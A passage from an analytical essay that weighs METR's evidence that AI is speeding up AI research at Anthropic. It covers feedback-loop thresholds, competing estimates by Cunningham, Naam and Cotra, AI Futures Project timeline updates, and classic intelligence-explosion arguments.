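The scores of Anthropic's public models could also fit the same rate of progress before and after a single jump in April 2026, when the company announced Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an early analysis of that jump, suggested that Mythos might have used an unusually large amount of computing power, in which case progress could later slow again.

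The unreleased models in METR's data make it hard to explain the speed-up by a jump alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimated speed-up was about 1.7 before METR added these models and 1.9 afterwards. But a jump combined with a steeper trend remains possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. If that is what happened, anyone who extends the 1.9 in a forecast is treating the jump as something that will recur every year.

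The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, commenting on METR's findings, proposed that Anthropic's recent speedup may have come from training models to reason at length rather than from AI assistance. OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began this kind of training. Anthropic's did the same about a year later, in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second doubling, the best models overall should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once.

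That would explain why the speed-up shrinks to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. It also fits METR's view that AI was not the only cause in late 2025, but it fits less well with METR's view that AI causes most of the speed-up today. Anthropic redacted the reasons for that latter view, so the public evidence isn't enough to settle the matter.

The tests are also becoming less useful. METR warns that models are close to the maximum score on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure in public models.

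### One-time, rising or self-sustaining

A doubled pace could be a one-time speed-up, after which progress continues at the new rate, or the pace could still be increasing. The increase could also be self-sustaining, meaning it would continue even if the company got no additional staff or computing power.

The table compares a one-time speed-up with a rising one. It gives pace as a multiple of the old pace, and progress as the number of years it would have taken at the old pace.

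| | Pace at the start | Pace after 12 months | Progress in the first year | Progress in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Rising steadily | 1 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

Both curves produce the same total after a year. They differ most after six months, by 0.22 years of progress at the old pace. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 AECI points a year, which makes this difference about 3.4 points. Two apparent versions of the same model differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points. A handful of models is too few to tell the curves apart reliably, but a second year of data would probably be enough.

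AI's contribution can also grow while the overall pace stays steady. METR's account suggests that other factors mattered more at first and AI matters more now. If the other factors were fading while AI's help increased, the trend line could stay straight for a while and then steepen.

More scores would not show whether a rising speed-up was self-sustaining, because outside inputs are growing too. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Such growth could speed up research considerably, but it can't continue for long, since a share can't exceed 100 percent. To find out whether progress would accelerate without that growth, researchers need to know how much each gain in capability adds to research.

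### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how large that addition would have to be. They rewrote the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three quantities:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling every year, which makes the return to research, the ratio of the two growth rates, equal to 1. It uses 6.5 for the last quantity, based on the relationship between computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

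The estimate of the actual figure starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, so the estimate starts from a gain of zero. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold over the same range would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

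The 9 percent is a generous estimate. The staff were describing Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, the figure means AI helps as much as giving every employee four hours for each hour worked, in meetings as well as in coding, which it considers very unlikely. Technical workers whom METR surveyed reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 percent per point. Labour is also only one part of research effort, so even a real fourfold gain for staff would raise total effort by less than fourfold.

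However, 9 percent is an average, and the return has probably been rising. If it had risen evenly from 2 percent for the first point to 16 percent for the last, the average would still be 9 percent, but the latest gains would already exceed the threshold. Anthropic's staff now informally report a gain of about twelvefold with unreleased models. The increase from fourfold to twelvefold would meet the threshold if capability rose by no more than about seven points between the two reports. At 29 points a year, it rose by about 17 points in those seven months, so the return was 6 or 7 percent per point. This check is rough because a point on Anthropic's index may not equal a point on the public one.

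The threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. The table keeps research effort tripling every year and changes only how fast algorithms improve.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 percent |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9 percent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 percent |

Cunningham and colleagues used the top row, but they also cite Anson Ho's estimate that all algorithmic improvements amount to tenfold a year. At that rate, a return of 9 percent per point would be enough. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold because companies run much more AI, the threshold would be above 15 percent. Their conclusion that the loop falls short is a reasonable best guess, but changing one input could reverse it.

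### A loop that is too weak can still double the pace

In September, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) used the same model to argue that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam, a futurist and novelist, expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but no sudden explosion. He argues that AI's impressive benchmark results shrink sharply in real research, that ideas get harder to find, and that companies may need better AI just to maintain their current pace.

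Suppose a strength of 1 is just enough for the loop to sustain itself. Naam's estimate is then 0.1 to 0.2, and the 9 percent figure corresponds to 0.56. A loop below 1 still speeds up progress as long as outside inputs keep growing. At a strength of 0.5, each unit of progress from new staff and chips makes AI better at research, which adds half a unit. That half adds a quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. In general:

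long-run speed-up = 1/(1 − strength of the loop)

| Strength of the loop | Long-run speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

METR's doubled pace is therefore compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself, but it is harder to reconcile with Naam's numbers. If AI alone has raised the pace 1.7-fold, the loop's strength should be at least 0.41, though it could be lower if a sudden increase in the use of AI has temporarily pushed the pace above its long-run level. If the true speed-up is 1.4, with AI again responsible for 80 percent of it, the strength needs to be only about 0.24, close to the top of Naam's range.

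METR's report undercuts Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration, at least at Anthropic, but it doesn't refute his conclusion that the loop is too weak to run away. That conclusion depends on further gains in capability adding about as much to research as past ones did, and Naam accepts that better data or a breakthrough could change that.

### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

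Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, draws a much more dramatic conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from the doubled pace to how much help Anthropic's researchers must be getting:

1. Capability grows through training compute and better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing at its old rate, doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times.
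2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power for experiments hasn't sped up, labour has to increase by the square of this factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so the help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra guesses that it must be about tenfold.

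This matches the twelvefold gain that staff reported, although Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. By the same calculation, going from twice the old pace to four times would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast and labour to increase 49-fold, even before discoveries get harder. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year depends on its opening condition, "if acceleration compounds". For that to happen, AI's help would have to grow fast enough to overcome these diminishing returns, and a year of data at a roughly doubled pace can't establish that it will.

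The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, also changed its forecasts because of METR's report. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had hardly moved. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather depend on alone than depend on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

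The 2027 date comes from several estimates. Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. In the full model's runs where AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the median is February 2027.

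The first three methods don't assume any further acceleration, so this forecast depends less on compounding than Cotra's. But they require a correct guess about how capable a system must be to replace a research team. If the last few tasks are much harder to automate than the earlier ones, a straight-line extrapolation will predict too early a date. Most of the methods also use data from Anthropic, so they confirm each other less than independent methods would. The forecasters have only preliminary ideas about why their model had been so wrong three months earlier.

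Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, which may no longer be true. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a news report that Anthropic has delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement.

### The pace of AI's effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but argue that the pace will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives that fits this view. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three.

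This disagreement with Cotra is partly about whether AI's capabilities or its effects on society matter more. Capabilities could explode inside a few companies while hospitals, courts and building firms took years to change how they work. Kapoor and colleagues' view depends on AI continuing to need such organisations, and the people in them, to have large effects. That has been true of every technology so far. It would be less true of AI that could run companies or build factories itself, and METR's data on well-specified tasks provide little evidence about how close such AI is. Kapoor and colleagues' argument also gives less reason to expect slow progress in AI research, because an AI company can use its own models as soon as it has trained them.

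### One route and a short stretch of the curve

The measurements cover AI helping people to improve AI software, which is one of the many routes that the abstract accounts leave open. They do not cover Vinge's brain implants or biologically improved minds. Even for AI, METR studied only one company and left open whether machines could soon improve their own hardware.

On that route, METR's findings support the condition, shared by every account, that better AI speeds up the making of better AI. This was a conjecture when Good and Vinge wrote. If METR is right about the cause, the effect is already large, even though the machines involved are not ultraintelligent and still work with human researchers. Yudkowsky's guess that the process could begin well below Good's threshold therefore seems more plausible, and Hanson's point that one team's tools rarely transform its own productivity seems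 weaker.

The later conditions remain almost untested. Chalmers's argument depends on gains continuing over dozens of generations, and Yudkowsky's depends on returns staying high until AI is far better than people at solving problems. A year of faster progress covers only the beginning of such a process, when curves that later diverge enormously still look alike. It also doesn't show how far away any limit is.
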